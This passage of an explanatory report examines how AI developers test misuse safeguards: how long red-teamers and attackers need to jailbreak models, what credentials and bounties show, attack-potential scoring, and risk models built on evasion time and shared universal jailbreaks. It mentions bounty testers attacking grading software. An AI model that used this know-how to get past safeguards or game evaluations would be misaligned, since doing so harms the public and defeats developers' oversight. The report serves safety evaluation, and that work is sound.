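Government efforts have lasted far longer than these short sessions. The Soviet organisation Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and worked on biological weapons for about two decades. Serious hacking campaigns can also be slow. Russian intelligence officers had broken into the network of the software company SolarWinds by September 2019, and the campaign did not become public until December 2020.

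One person working full time for a year puts in about 2,000 hours, which is about 13 times as long as Hong and colleagues scheduled for each participant and about 150 times as long as the longest task in Zhang and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because members of a cult or an intelligence agency don't spend every day on one project, and some of their time is spent waiting. It also doesn't show how many attackers would persist for a year. But even the longest uplift trials cover only a small part of the work a serious group could do.

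Aum's biological programme failed despite having years to work, which is also a reason to doubt that people without AI always catch up. A model might have made a large difference that extra time could not if the cult mainly lacked knowledge or good advice, but it might have helped much less if the main problem was practical skill or management. A trial that lasts a few hours can't show how much a model would have helped, because it ends long before participants would reach the point where Aum got stuck.

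An attacker who starts a long project today will also have better models by the end. A trial tests the models available when it runs, so even a perfect one-year trial would understate the help available to someone who starts when the results come out.

### Can advantages make up for lost time?

Developers can't run a five-year test before each release, so the usual remedy is to give testers advantages that a real attacker would lack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests telling red teams exactly how the safeguards work, or making the safeguards easier to attack by loosening their thresholds.

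If the testers' advantage makes every hour k times as productive, 40 hours of testing equal 40k hours of an ordinary attacker's time. To match a full-time year of 2,000 hours, the testers would need a k of 50. A developer could estimate k by having two similar groups attack an older system, one with the advantage and one without, and comparing how long they take to break it. The estimate might not carry over to a newer system, but it would be better than a guess.

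The advantage also has to replace the work the attacker would have spent the time on. If an attacker would need months to work out how the safeguards operate, an explanation on the first day could replace nearly all of that time. It would not replace months of building software or the chance that someone else publishes a useful weakness in the meantime, and it can't supply a rare talent the team lacks.

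Loosening the thresholds weakens the target instead of helping the testers. If a skilled team can't break the weaker version, the real one is probably at least as strong. But this makes up for short sessions only with attacks that the safeguards partly detect. If a classifier scores an attack as harmless, the attack gets through at either threshold, and the testers need just as long to find it.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe, sets a stricter requirement. Before claiming that a red team is competitive with malicious users, a developer must identify who those users might be, their resources and their motivation. Evaluators need this information to decide whether k should be 5 or 500.

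The same paper describes another way to allow for the extra effort, which it calls a margin of safety. Testers give the model easier versions of a dangerous task. If it fails even those, a longer effort is less likely to make it dangerous. This works well for weak models, but it is now of little use for testing hacking ability, because the newest models solve even the hardest tests AISI has built.

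Switching off the safeguards in an uplift trial saves participants all the time an attacker would need to find a jailbreak. Researchers could also save weeks by starting participants halfway through a project or giving them the key documents, but this is riskier because it might remove the part where the model helps most, as may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' virology task.

Instead of giving beginners months to practice, researchers can also test a skilled user or the model alone. This is easy on written tasks, and the LAB-Bench scores suggest that it would reveal much of the help that novices fail to get. In a laboratory, someone still has to do the work by hand, and an advantage on the computer does not shorten the time it takes to learn that work.

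## How do credentials stand in for diligence that nobody can see?

A developer can log testers' hours and tell them how the safeguards work, but it can't see how hard they think. One expert may check every claim in a model's answer while another skims it, and both leave the same record. Developers describe testers' qualifications partly to reassure readers that the testers were diligent. Since the 1970s, economists have studied both effort that employers can't observe and qualifications that people acquire to prove their quality.

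### Hidden effort

*Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) models an employer who sees a worker's results but not the worker's effort. Results depend on both effort and luck, so a bad result could come from low effort or bad luck. A worker on a fixed fee has no financial reason to try hard. Paying by results gives the worker one, but also makes the worker bear the risk of bad luck.

If the employer is indifferent to risk, the best contract satisfies

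1/U′(s) = λ + μ(f_a/f),

where s is the worker's pay, U′(s) is the value to the worker of one more dollar, and λ and μ are constants. The probability of the observed result is f, and f_a is how fast that probability changes as effort increases. Pay should therefore be higher for results that are typical of hard work.

Red-teamers may most often find nothing, which is weak evidence about their effort. Suppose a careful tester has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious weakness in a strong system, and a careless one has a 2 percent chance. If the developer initially thinks a tester is equally likely to be careful or careless, finding a weakness raises the probability that the tester is careful from 50 to 83 percent, while finding nothing lowers it only to 48 percent.

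Holmström also showed that extra information improves the contract unless the result alone already reveals everything that information could about effort. A detailed record of failed attempts would usually improve the contract. If 90 percent of careful testers and 30 percent of careless ones leave such a record, a tester who found nothing but left one has about a 73 percent probability of being careful.

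A doctorate doesn't show how hard its holder worked on a particular study, because they earned it years earlier and keep it however little they do. But it can help a developer interpret other evidence of effort. Suppose the developer plants a known flaw that careful experts find 95 percent of the time and careless experts find 50 percent of the time. A careless expert is then ten times as likely to miss it as a careful one, so an expert's miss is evidence of carelessness. If novices rarely find the flaw however hard they try, a novice's miss is almost no evidence of how hard they tried.

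### What a doctorate signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how a qualification can be informative even if earning it taught its holder nothing useful. In Spence's example, workers in one group each produce 1 unit of value and workers in another produce 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Reaching education level y costs a worker in the first group y and a worker in the second y/2, perhaps because studying is easier for the second group. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches some level y* and 1 to everyone else.

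Either group gains 1 from the higher wage. The less productive workers won't study for it if the required education, y*, is above 1, and the more productive ones will if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. This works because studying costs more for the less productive workers, whom the requirement is meant to exclude.

A doctorate in virology is evidence of ability, because someone with no talent for biology would find it very hard to complete. It is at most weak evidence of effort on a particular day, because a lazy holder may have found it no harder to earn than a diligent one. Few people finish a doctorate without persistence, but persistence with their own research may not carry over to reading dozens of strangers' transcripts.

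Claims that are easy to fake fail Spence's test. Applicants to Anthropic's first bounty rated their own experience, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, so anyone could have claimed to hunt bugs full time. A list of past jailbreaks that other companies have confirmed would be much harder to fake.

### When a reputation is enough

Credentials can also encourage effort by giving their holders something to lose. People on a fixed wage may still work hard because future employers will judge them by their results. The economist Eugene Fama made this argument informally, and Holmström later turned it into a mathematical model. In that model, the incentive weakens as employers learn how good someone is. A young researcher may therefore have more reason to impress than a famous professor, although the professor has more to lose from a public mistake.

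Whether an expert's reputation is enough to motivate careful testing depends on the chance that somebody discovers a missed weakness. Suppose that careful testing costs the expert an extra $2,000, and that the expert would lose a reputation worth $100,000 if a miss were discovered. There is a 50 percent chance that a serious weakness exists, and careful work raises the chance of finding it by 40 percentage points. Carelessness therefore adds 20 percentage points to the chance that a real weakness is missed. If the public always found out, carelessness would cost the expert $20,000 on average, far more than the $2,000 it saves. If the public finds out less than 10 percent of the time, the average loss is below $2,000, and the expert saves money by being careless.

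A jailbreak that testers miss is fairly likely to be discovered, because many people attack a popular model after its release and anyone who succeeds can show the result. A tester who had vouched for the safeguards might look foolish within days.

A biologist who wrongly marks a dangerous answer as harmless puts their reputation at much less risk. The error would be exposed only if another expert reviewed the same answer or someone followed it, and most such errors probably go unnoticed. If the system card describes the graders only as "experts", readers also won't know whom to blame.

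Reputation therefore gives experts the least incentive to be careful with the judgements that most require a doctorate. Many experts surely do this work carefully anyway, out of professional pride or concern about the danger, but their credentials don't show which ones do.

### What inspectors record

Factory inspections provide some evidence on whether training and experience go with more thorough work. Large brands send auditors to their suppliers to look for violations of labour and safety rules. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers to study what affects the number of violations auditors record.

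Teams recorded fewer violations when they had less experience or less training, when they were all male, when they had visited the supplier before, and when the supplier, not the buyer, paid their fees. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, interprets higher counts as a sign of stricter auditing.

This supports using credentials, with some reservations. The data come from ordinary audits, not an experiment, so experienced teams may have visited worse factories. An auditor's experience is also more relevant to the job than a red-teamer's doctorate usually is. The best equivalent in red-teaming would be experience attacking models.

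The finding about payment matters because AI developers usually choose and pay their own outside testers. A developer that lists its testers' degrees but not who paid them omits a factor that also affected the auditors' results. The lower counts on repeat visits are harder to interpret. The supplier may have fixed its problems, or the auditors may have become more lenient or stopped looking in new places. The same uncertainty applies when a developer keeps hiring the same red team and it reports fewer problems.

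### Who succeeds at attacking AI

Since domain expertise and evasion skill don't always go together, two specialists can do much better as a team than either alone. Suppose a virologist has a 5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards and a 90 percent chance of recognising a dangerous answer, while a skilled jailbreaker has a 40 percent chance of getting past them and a 30 percent chance of recognising the danger. If the two steps are independent, the virologist alone finds and recognises a dangerous answer 4.5 percent of the time, and the jailbreaker alone does so 12 percent of the time. If the jailbreaker attacks and the virologist judges the answers, they succeed 36 percent of the time.

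Anthropic's bounties already separate jailbreaking a model from judging its answers. In both *Constitutional Classifiers* and its follow-up, a language model graded the answers against detailed rubrics. Testers could therefore succeed without knowing any biology, as long as the rubrics contained the necessary expertise.

Studies of who gets past AI safeguards mostly measure experience with AI or hacking, and none described here tests whether a biology degree helps. An early one, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before, through social media and word of mouth. It sorted them into novices and experts and let half of each group use ChatGPT to write their attacks. Participants often succeeded whatever their expertise. However, safeguards were much weaker then, and because nearly anyone could get past them, the study doesn't show who would do best against stronger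 ones.

HackerOne and Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers, ran a ten-day AI red-teaming competition in September 2025. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 217 of the 504 people who registered were active. About 98 percent of the active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34 percent, or some 15 percent of everyone who registered, solved the last one. Having taken part in such a contest is therefore a weak credential, much weaker than having solved its last task.

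*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares participants' scores in a hacking contest with their self-reported skills. Participants used AI to solve security puzzles, so the contest didn't measure skill at jailbreaking. People who reported expertise in both AI and hacking contests generally scored highest. Of those who reported AI expertise but little contest expertise, 64 percent achieved intermediate or high scores. Of those who reported neither, 85 percent solved at most one puzzle.

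Only three participants had at least intermediate contest expertise but little knowledge of AI, and two of them solved at most one challenge. The results suggest that evaluators should ask testers about their experience with AI as well as their professional background, though three people are too few to show that hacking skill is of little use without AI skill. The same pattern might explain why specialists in attacking models broke a system that a bounty crowd had not fully broken.

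### How well expert graders agree

If domain expertise guarantees a sound judgement, experts who grade the same answers should reach similar conclusions. One measure of this is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often two graders agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 percent of answers and chance alone would produce 50 percent, kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

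Agreement between experts can be poor at first. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on web attacks, pairs of experts began with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.41 for their total scores, and some pairs agreed no better than chance on completeness. After the experts calibrated their standards, the kappas for total scores rose to between 0.93 and 0.97.

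Calibration can lead experts to agree on the same mistake, so a check by someone who didn't take part in it is more convincing. A fourth expert's scores matched the others' well on the main data, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. On a separate validation set, the correlation was only 0.59.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, asked three specialists in chemical and biological safety to score 100 items without knowing which model had produced them. Half the items tested the models' defences and half were harmful responses. The specialists' scores agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 and 0.85, but the kappas for their verdicts were lower, at 0.71 and 0.68. Two experts may reach opposite verdicts when their scores are similar but fall on either side of a pass mark. One of the three was consistently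 stricter and never used the top of the scale for harmful responses.

Experts can disagree much more when they come from different fields. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an unreleased Amazon model. More than 500 non-experts planned fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without the model. Each had six hours to write a plan, and some had another four hours to revise it with the model's help.

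Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The technical experts had completed or nearly completed a relevant doctorate, had worked on such weapons, or had decades of experience with nuclear reactors. The operational experts had learned about terrorism or organised crime through research or long service in the military, intelligence or police. At least two experts of each kind graded every plan, and another expert graded it if their scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or 30 percentage points on a probability.

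For the biological plans written with the model's help, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6 percent, while the operational experts put it at 19.6 percent. The researchers used the lower average, which fell below their warning threshold of 4 percent. A simple average of the two would have been about 11 percent. Using the lower figure makes sense if a technical failure alone can stop an attack. The choice didn't change the overall result for biology, because the trial found no material uplift there. Still, the choice of which credentials to trust affected this number more than any ordinary disagreement between two biologists would.

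The graders also had to allow for the participants' limited time. They were told that a real attacker might have weeks or months to prepare, and that they should not mark down a plan for being brief if its author could probably have supplied the details. The experts' judgement therefore stood in for hours of work that nobody had done, and the trial had no way to check whether they had guessed correctly.

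The effort that goes into grading is also hidden. The trial produced about 700 plans, each evaluated four to six times, so the average expert completed about 40 to 60 evaluations. A second grader makes carelessness easier to notice, because an unusual score brings in another expert. But if two tired graders both gave middling scores, their scores would agree and attract no attention.

Automated graders don't get tired, but experts have to check their scores. The grader in *FUSE* ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts did, but scored them about 24 points higher on the defence tests and 18 points higher on harmful responses. On the defence tests, its scores differed most from the experts' in the most unsafe cases, making those cases look safer than they were.

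### Paying for results

A bounty avoids much of this by rewarding what testers find. The developer doesn't need to see their effort or check their degrees, because it can test whether a jailbreak works. A bounty is also open to talented people who have no formal qualifications.

A bounty even does some of the sorting that credentials do. Suppose a tester expects to work 100 hours for a $15,000 reward, the highest in Anthropic's first bounty. Someone with a 50 percent chance of success can expect to earn an average of $75 an hour, while someone with a 2 percent chance can expect only $3. People who know they are good therefore have more reason to take part, just as more able workers in Spence's model have more reason to study. But people often misjudge their chances, and a skilled consultant with a steady income may not want to risk 100 hours of unpaid work.

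The payout threshold also gives testers a reason to stop. In a bounty like Anthropic's, where half the detail of an unprotected model's answer is enough, a tester who reaches that level after 30 hours might reach 80 percent after another 30, but would earn nothing more for that answer. The developer then knows that someone reached the threshold, but not how much more detail the same method could draw out. Paying more for more detailed answers would reduce this problem, but it would also reward testers for drawing out more dangerous material.

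Bounties also direct effort toward whatever they pay for. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how incentive theory moved from simple pay for performance to employees with several tasks. If an employer rewards only the task that is easy to measure, employees neglect the others. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher gave students the answers to a state skills test to improve the teacher's performance rating. Bounty hunters have a similar reason to attack the grading software, as some did in Anthropic's first programme, and little reason to write careful notes on failed attacks. If nobody wins the bounty, those notes would be among the best evidence of how hard people tried.

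A developer could pay a modest fee for a documented search and a bonus for any jailbreak found. The fee would attract people who can't afford to risk working unpaid, and the bonus would give them a reason to keep searching.

### Scoring time and expertise together

Evaluators of security products have long needed to compare attacks that require different amounts of time and skill. Many use the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying products such as smartcards and network equipment. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) describes how to calculate "attack potential", the effort an attack requires, by adding up points for five factors.

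| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find, develop and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; each further month adds 3 points up to four months (13), then 2 points up to six months (17); anything longer gets 19 |
| General technical expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
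| Window of opportunity (access needed and risk of detection) | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none means the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

The total determines the rating. A company seeking certification for a product chooses one of five levels of vulnerability testing, and the product fails if an attack on it is too easy for that level.

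| Total | Attack potential required | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

Suppose one expert finds a universal jailbreak for an AI model in a week, using public knowledge and an ordinary computer, with no risk of detection. The attack gets 1 point for time, 6 for expertise and none for the other factors. The total of 7 is in the Basic range, so the model would fail at every level.

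Changing one or two assumptions produces very different ratings.

| Invented case | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, one week | 7 | Basic |
| A jailbreaker and a virologist, one week | 9 | Basic |
| One expert, one week, with specialised attack software | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| One expert, one week, with a risk that the developer notices | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| A layman, three months | 10 | Enhanced-Basic |
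| One expert, three months | 16 | Moderate |
| One expert, more than six months | 25 | Beyond High |

The second case gets 8 points for expertise because the attack requires expert skill in two entirely different fields. Adding more people with the same skill would not change the score, so the scale has no equivalent of person-hours. In the fourth case, the evaluator treats a week of access as a "moderate" window of opportunity, because the developer might detect the attacker and close the account.

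This method has some advantages over a bare count of hours. It treats expertise as part of what an attack requires, whereas a system card may present it as a reason to trust the testers. It also requires evaluators to state their assumptions about access, equipment and inside knowledge, and it allows for attackers who substitute one resource for another. For example, testers who receive a confidential explanation of the safeguards have "restricted" knowledge, and an attack that depends on it gets 3 more points than one that needs only public information.

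But the scale is too coarse for many AI results. The AISI tests that took 10 minutes and more than seven hours both fit within a day, so both get 0 points for time. Unless the second attack also needed more skill or better equipment, this increase in time, the best-known improvement in AI safeguards, would not change the rating.

Adding the points also assumes that expertise saves a fixed amount of time, however long the task is. A layman's three-month attack scores the same as an expert's one-month attack, and a layman's four-month attack scores the same as an expert's two-month one, so expertise saves about two months in both cases. But an expert may well work several times as fast as a layman, in which case the saving would grow with the length of the task. If a layman could never finish the task, no amount of extra time would make up for the missing skill.

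The table rates any attack that takes an expert more than six months as "Beyond High", even if everything else about it is easy, so seven months counts the same as five years. A product can therefore pass the strictest level even if a determined group could break it in seven months. Common Criteria acknowledges that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also warns that several weaknesses together may justify a lower rating than any one of them alone.

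The calculation rates a particular attack, so it is of little use for assessing a search that found nothing. An evaluator can estimate the points for an attack that someone might develop, but can't derive a score solely from 3,000 hours without a jailbreak.

Finding a jailbreak may take an expert weeks, while using a published one may take a beginner minutes. For certain hardware devices, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, scores finding and using an attack separately, then adds the scores. The smartcard version of the scoring table also has separate columns for the two stages, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), which sets standards for secure devices. For a jailbreak, the separate scores would be more useful than the sum, because others can skip the first stage once the method is public.

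Some researchers doubt that attackers' effort fits on a single scale. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine-learning systems in self-driving vehicles, uses four values and requires evaluators to interpret each one separately. This keeps information that a total would hide, but it doesn't show which of two attacks is easier if one takes more time and the other more skill.

Standards bodies are now adapting the calculation to AI. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposed standard on image recognition, argues that the general table needs changes or extra guidance before evaluators can apply it to deep learning. It suggests including the computing time an attack needs and the number of queries it sends to the model. The German standards body DIN lists the project as a working draft that began in September 2025. ISO published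 a new edition of the general methodology in May 2026, so evaluators should check its table before reusing the 2022 values given here.

A European standard, the *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), also sets requirements for evaluators, defines their skill levels, and estimates the work needed for each task so that an evaluation can fit within a planned time. Two laboratories that follow it should at least start with comparable people and similar amounts of time, but their clients still can't see how hard each evaluator tried.

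## How can hours be turned into an estimate of risk?

A Common Criteria score shows how much effort an attack takes, but not how many people would make that effort or how much harm they would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate both. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a chosen level. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer measures how long testers need to get past the safeguards, then estimates how many attackers would give up before spending that long.

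The attackers in the example are novices, people with little experience in the hazardous field and less than $30,000 to spend. Their work counts as an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on it.

### From evasion time to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Each tester then tries to get the model to answer as many of them as possible. The developer plots the number of answers against the time spent evading the safeguards, which gives one curve per tester. Partial answers count too, on a scale from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

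Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Experts' estimates |
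| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts' estimates |
| T, with probability density f_T(t) | Time an attacker is willing to spend | Experts' estimates |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt succeeds after time t if the developer releases no AI assistant | Experts' estimates |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts' estimates, informed by tests of the model's abilities |
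| Q | Requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards | Experts' estimates, informed by the same tests |
| r | Number of requests the attacker has made so far | Varies |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | Red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with safeguards | Calculation |

Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days. The model assumes that the attacker ends up in the same position either way, only later:

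p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The expected harm per year with safeguards is

R_post = aD ∫₀^∞ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt.

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The risk without the assistant, R_none, has the same form, with p_none in place of p_post. The paper prints p_pre in that equation, apparently by mistake, since p_none is the term that matches its definitions. Uplift in this model is the extra harm per year, R_post − R_none.

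### A worked example

Suppose an attacker needs answers to 200 requests and makes 10 a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 0.2 days per request, it adds 40 days, and the work takes 60. Suppose the time attackers keep trying before they give up follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. The share still trying after t days is then e^(−t/30), which is 51 percent at 20 days and 14 percent at 60.

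Estimating the risk requires a few more invented numbers. In this example, there is one attempt a year. An attacker who gets all 200 answers has a 10 percent chance of success, and an attacker who gets fewer always fails. Without AI, the same work takes 90 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who last | Expected successes per century | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90 | 5% | 0.5 | – |
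| Model without safeguards | 20 | 51% | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Safeguards that add 0.2 days per request | 60 | 14% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Safeguards, but the attacker finds a universal jailbreak in 10 days | 30 | 37% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Safeguards, but someone has published a universal jailbreak | About 20 | 51% | 5.1 | 4.6 |

Multiplying the last column by D gives the uplift per century. Safeguards that slow down every request remove about four fifths of it. If they added more than 70 days, the formula would give a negative uplift, which would mean that releasing the model made the world safer. But a real attacker would probably stop using the model, so the uplift would be roughly zero.

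The result depends heavily on patience, which experts have to guess because nobody can survey would-be attackers. If mean patience is 30 days, the extra 40 days of evasion cut the share of attackers who finish by 74 percent. The reduction would be 98 percent if the mean were 10 days and 36 percent if it were 90 days.

### Hours per request and hours per discovery

The table shows far more risk when an attacker needs 10 days to find a universal jailbreak than when each request takes 0.2 days of extra work, even though 10 days sounds like a much bigger obstacle. Working around the safeguards separately for 200 requests takes 40 days in total, whereas a universal jailbreak only has to be found once and adds almost no time to each later request.

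Red-team results don't always show which kind of effort they measure. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four participants who passed all eight questions in the February 2025 demonstration needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Even after seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours.

A single 50-hour search would add about six eight-hour days to the example, and 42 percent of attackers would last long enough to finish. If each of the 200 requests after that took three hours, the total would be about 101 days, longer than doing the work without AI. The contest result is therefore consistent with both a weak obstacle and one that makes the model useless to the attacker. The actual delay is probably somewhere in between, because people get faster with practice.

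A jailbreak may also stop working before the attacker has finished. Suppose the developer blocks it after 10 days of use, when the attacker has 100 answers. If finding a new jailbreak takes another 10 days, the project takes 40 days in total, and 26 percent of attackers keep going that long instead of 37 percent.

### Testers and attackers

Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be better on average than novice attackers, so that the measured times underestimate how long novices would take. The developer in their paper hires contractors who are skilled at evasion and hold no shares in the company. It pays them a wage plus a bonus for results, and drops those who do much worse than the others. A public bounty adds people with different ideas.

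This is a sensible way to choose testers, but their average times can still mislead. If half of attackers need 10 days to evade the safeguards and the other half need 70, the average is 40 days, as in the example, but 21 percent of attackers finish (37 percent of the fast half and 5 percent of the slow half). If everyone needed 40 days, only 14 percent would finish. A developer should therefore use the whole range of testers' curves, as the paper proposes, and not just the mean.

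Restricting the risk model to novices also leaves out skilled groups, some of which have worked for years. To estimate the risk from those groups, the developer would need different testers and different estimates of how long they would keep trying.

Extending the curves is even harder. If testers would find a universal jailbreak on the tenth day but stop on the ninth, their curves are flat at zero. Extending those curves predicts that no attacker will ever get an answer, but in the example, 37 percent of attackers would get all 200 answers.

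Extrapolation can instead make the model look too dangerous. Testers can work on the requests in any order, so they will probably start with the easy ones. In Anthropic's first bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and only four answered the hardest. If attackers need the hard answers too, extrapolating from the easy ones will underestimate how long the hard ones take.

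### Costs other than time

In the equations, an AI assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt needs. The number of attempts, a, stays the same whether or not the assistant is available. But a helpful assistant might lead more people to try, and fear of arrest might stop some people who have plenty of time.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes more of these effects. Its nine models of cyberattacks estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they cause. Human experts and language models playing experts made the estimates from AI systems' scores on two hacking benchmarks, but those scores don't show how long an attacker would need to get past the systems' safeguards.

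An attacker can also spend money instead of time. Timm and colleagues estimated that their automated search would find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A novice with $30,000 could afford either, and the search would take little of their time once the software was ready. For the two models that resisted the search, the lower limit on the cost was $14,200. That is also within the novice's budget, but the real cost could be far higher.

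These differences also give attackers a reason to switch models. If one developer's safeguards add 40 days and a rival's equally capable model costs $58 to jailbreak, a sensible attacker will use the rival's. Strong safeguards on the first model then do little to prevent the attack. Its developer could fairly argue that the model adds little risk, but so could every developer with a poorly safeguarded rival. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic separates the risk its models add from the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices, and judges both to be very low but not negligible.

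### When jailbreaks are shared

The model also treats attempts as independent, but one attacker can give another a jailbreak, which changes the second attacker's chance of success. If each attempt's chance stayed the same, the average would be the same whether or not successes clustered. Ten attempts with a 1 percent chance each would still produce 0.1 successes on average.

Once people share jailbreaks, risk depends more on the total hours everyone spends than on the hours one person needs. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes 5,000 hours on average, far more than most novices would spend. If the public spends 10,000 hours a month attacking the model, it will find about two a month. If one finder in ten publishes, a new jailbreak becomes public about 150 days after the developer fixes the last one. A working jailbreak is then public about 3 percent of the time if each fix takes five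 days, and about 17 percent of the time if each takes 30 days.

Doubling the hours per discovery would roughly halve these percentages, and so would fixing jailbreaks twice as fast. A large number of red-teaming hours is therefore much more reassuring when the developer fixes jailbreaks in days rather than months.

Anthropic predicted in May 2025 that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In the worked example, an attacker gets about 3.3 answers on an ordinary day and 10 on a day when a public jailbreak works. If one works one day in ten, the project takes 50 days instead of 60, and 19 percent of attackers finish. If one works one day in five, the project takes about 43 days, and 24 percent finish.

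This calculation assumes that attackers can't use more than 10 answers a day. If they could ask all 200 questions at once and save the answers, a single day with a working jailbreak would be enough. Clymer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that extra requests bring no meaningful benefit. Anthropic likewise expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, but says it cannot be confident that a short session would not help a great deal. The value of fixing a jailbreak quickly depends largely on how much an attacker can gain from a short session.

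### Testing after release

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose inputs that overstate the risk. Their red team also keeps working for months after release, when it searches the internet for new jailbreaks and may buy them on black markets. If someone publishes a jailbreak, the testers' evasion times fall and the estimated risk rises. Continued testing addresses the problem of sharing well, as long as the testers hear about a jailbreak as soon as attackers do. It also reduces the need to extrapolate.

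When the estimate approaches the developer's limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The researchers call the month arbitrary, but they tested it in a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, attackers still needed time to finish their projects, so the risk took three months to pass the limit and a one-month response would have been fast enough.

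The delay depends on those settings. In the worked example, someone who starts on the day a jailbreak appears can finish in 20 days, before the month is over. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt more attempts, which seems optimistic. The researchers acknowledge that a month is too long for attacks that take only days and leave that problem open.

Choosing cautious inputs also has a drawback, because the errors multiply. If a, D and the increase in attackers' chance of success are each twice their true values, the estimated uplift is eight times too high. The researchers warn that such estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. For p_none, the cautious estimate is a low one. A high estimate, although it seems pessimistic, makes the uplift smaller because it implies that attackers would often succeed without the model.

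### A many-step model

An appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* contains a simpler model that doesn't use hours. In it, an attacker must complete N steps in a row. The chance of completing each step is 95 percent if the AI's answer gives full detail, 50 percent if it gives half the detail and 5 percent otherwise. Based on their most successful tester, the researchers assumed that an attacker gets full detail 60 percent of the time and half the detail 40 percent.

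The average chance per step with safeguards is therefore 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.77^50, or about 1 in 470,000. Without safeguards it is 0.95^50, or 7.7 percent, which is about 36,000 times as high. The paper gives a reduction of about 100,000 times, probably because it reports the median of its simulations, whereas this calculation gives the average, which a few lucky attackers raise.

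The result depends heavily on the number of steps. For a 10-step process, the same safeguards reduce the chance of success only about eightfold. The researchers describe the model as an illustration and note that real steps depend on one another and differ in difficulty, and that people can recover from mistakes.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the attacker can recover from failures. If an attacker can notice each failure and retry that step once with the same chance of success, the chance of completing all 50 steps rises to 88 percent without safeguards and 6.6 percent with them. The safeguards then reduce the chance of success by a factor of 13, compared with 36,000 without retries. Retries take time, however, so an attacker might still give up before finishing. A fuller model would account for both the quality of the answers and the attacker's patience.

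### What developers have used

In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute presents the safety-case model as one possible approach and expects developers to adapt it. No developer appears to have published a release decision based on such a model in 2025 or 2026.

Anthropic came closest to having the necessary data but rejected this use of them in its May 2025 report. It wrote that it could not make confident quantitative statements about catastrophic risk from this kind of misuse. Instead, it adopted a "largely qualitative" standard, which required significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It used the 50-hour figure to calculate that its bounty's top reward of $26,000 came to $520 an hour.

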